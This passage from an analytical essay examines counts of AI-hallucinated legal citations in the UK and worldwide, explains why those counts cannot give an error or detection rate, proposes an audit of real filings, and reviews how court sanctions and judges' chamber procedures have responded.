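The British list grew from 76 entries on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 eight weeks later. Charlotin's worldwide figures, however, seem to show a decline, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had only 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He mostly credits better AI tools for the decline, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

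Some of this decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October. The database therefore grew by 150 cases in about six weeks, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have come from earlier quarters. The fall from the first quarter to the third may still be real, since it amounts to 86 cases.

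### Why the counts give no failure rate

Nobody can calculate how often lawyers file AI errors, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents they file. The 800 known cases would be 0.08% of the total if lawyers have filed one million such documents since ChatGPT appeared, and 0.004% if they have filed 20 million.

Many errors also never reach a database because nobody notices them or because the judge does not mention them in a decision. If only one bad filing in 50 ends up in the database, 800 known cases mean 40,000 bad filings, which is 4% of one million documents or 0.2% of 20 million. If the database is complete and there are 20 million documents, the failure rate is 0.004%, a thousand times lower than 4%.

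The counts are even less useful for estimating the detection rate, because successful checks leave no public record. The database would look the same whether reviewers caught 99 errors or only one for every error they filed.

For the same reason, Lee's figures don't show that lawyers are more careful than people who represent themselves. The two groups may use AI for different numbers of documents, and judges may be more suspicious of one group than the other. A falling count could mean that better tools are inventing fewer cases, that reviewers are catching more of them, or that the remaining errors are harder for courts to see.

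### Skipped checks or a limit on expertise?

Most of the known errors were easy to check. Anyone at Pinsent Masons could have looked up the rule in a minute, and the AI program's replies had repeatedly recommended doing so. This suggests that the cases show people skipping checks, much as surgical teams tick checklist items they have not done, and are weak evidence about whether careful experts can detect subtle errors. Goodman likewise calls the Pinsent Masons case a failure of governance, not technology. A firm could prevent many such errors by having software look up every citation.

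Sullivan & Cromwell's case fits this reading less well. The firm had a citation review in addition to its AI rules, and the errors got past both. The reviewers may have skipped their checks, or they may have opened the right court decisions and missed the false quotations.

The more worrying reading is that firms that miss easy errors will miss more of the subtle ones. A simple argument supports this when reviewers can find an error only by opening the source. Suppose a reviewer tries to open 80% of the cited cases. They will catch nearly 80% of the invented cases, because a search for a case that does not exist fails at once. If they notice the error in only 60% of the misdescribed decisions they open, they will catch 48% of the misdescribed cases (80% × 60%). Even if they noticed every misdescription in the decisions they opened, they would catch at most 80%.

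Expertise can overcome this limit. A lawyer who knows a decision well may notice that a brief has its outcome backwards without opening the decision. But an expert may also accept a false quotation because it supports a rule they know is correct. The published cases also don't show how many subtle errors get through, since they come from firms where something went wrong.

If lawyers were filing subtle AI errors, court records would miss many of them. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 misdescriptions of real ones, and opponents or judges notice half of the invented cases but only 5% of the misdescriptions. The public record would then contain 500 invented cases and 50 misdescriptions, so invented cases would make up 91% of the known errors even though they were only half of those filed.

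In Goodman's article, David Howorth of the contract software company Avvoka similarly calls invented citations "the most obvious kind of AI error" and worries more about a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Those tests measured the drafts but not whether lawyers would have corrected them.

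An audit of real filings could measure how often errors get through. Auditors would choose one citation at random from each of a large number of briefs, and two lawyers would independently read the cited decision and judge whether it supported the claim. The audit would also need to include briefs from before ChatGPT, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had AI. Distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,100 briefs from each period. At 15 minutes per citation, each lawyer would spend about 550 hours reading, which a university or a court system could fund.

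Such an audit would show whether misdescriptions had become more common. To determine whether AI had caused the change, the auditors would also need to know which briefs involved AI. Contracts would be harder to audit because they are usually confidential, and an auditor might need to know what the client wanted before calling a clause wrong.

### What sanctions have changed

Early fines were small. The fine in *Mata* was $5,000, and Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, mentions one of $2,000 in 2024. Some later sanctions were harsher. A judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal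 judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

Other penalties remained small. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the judge fined the lawyer but decided not to penalise the firm. That amount is trivial for a large firm, although the embarrassment may not be.

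A larger penalty makes it worthwhile to check documents that are less likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, where one missed error in ten comes to light, a $5,000 fine justifies a $20 check only if at least 5% of documents contain an error, while a $39,000 penalty justifies it if about 0.6% do. But if the errors are subtle and only one in a hundred comes to light, even the larger penalty justifies the check only when more than 6% of documents are wrong. Sanctions therefore give lawyers more reason to look for errors that other people can easily find than for subtle ones.

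It also matters whom judges punish. In a Delaware federal case, three lawyers broke professional rules, but the judge fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it. Sparing that lawyer may have been fair, but it doesn't mean a late review is good enough. Mullen was stricter with supervisors and criticised the two senior lawyers at Pinsent Masons by name, although neither had used the AI program.

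Courts can reduce the temptation to hide errors by being lenient with lawyers who admit them. Mullen wrote that if Pinsent Masons had explained the false rule honestly when he first questioned it, he might have done no more than make sure the clients did not bear the cost. Sullivan & Cromwell listed even its minor errors within days. A lawyer who expects to be fired for admitting any error may still invent an excuse, so a firm's own response to errors matters as much as the court's.

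English judges have also begun to hold managers responsible. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 decision that Mullen quotes, the High Court told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures to ensure everyone using AI understands their duties. It warned that judges would ask in future cases whether they had done so. Pinsent Masons had a written policy when it wrote its false letters, so a policy is not enough by itself.

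The two American judges whose staff used AI changed their procedures. Neals banned AI in his chambers and introduced several levels of review. Wingate now requires an independent second review and has staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft. This should stop invented citations, because staff cannot print a case that does not exist, but someone still has to read the printouts to catch a misdescribed case.
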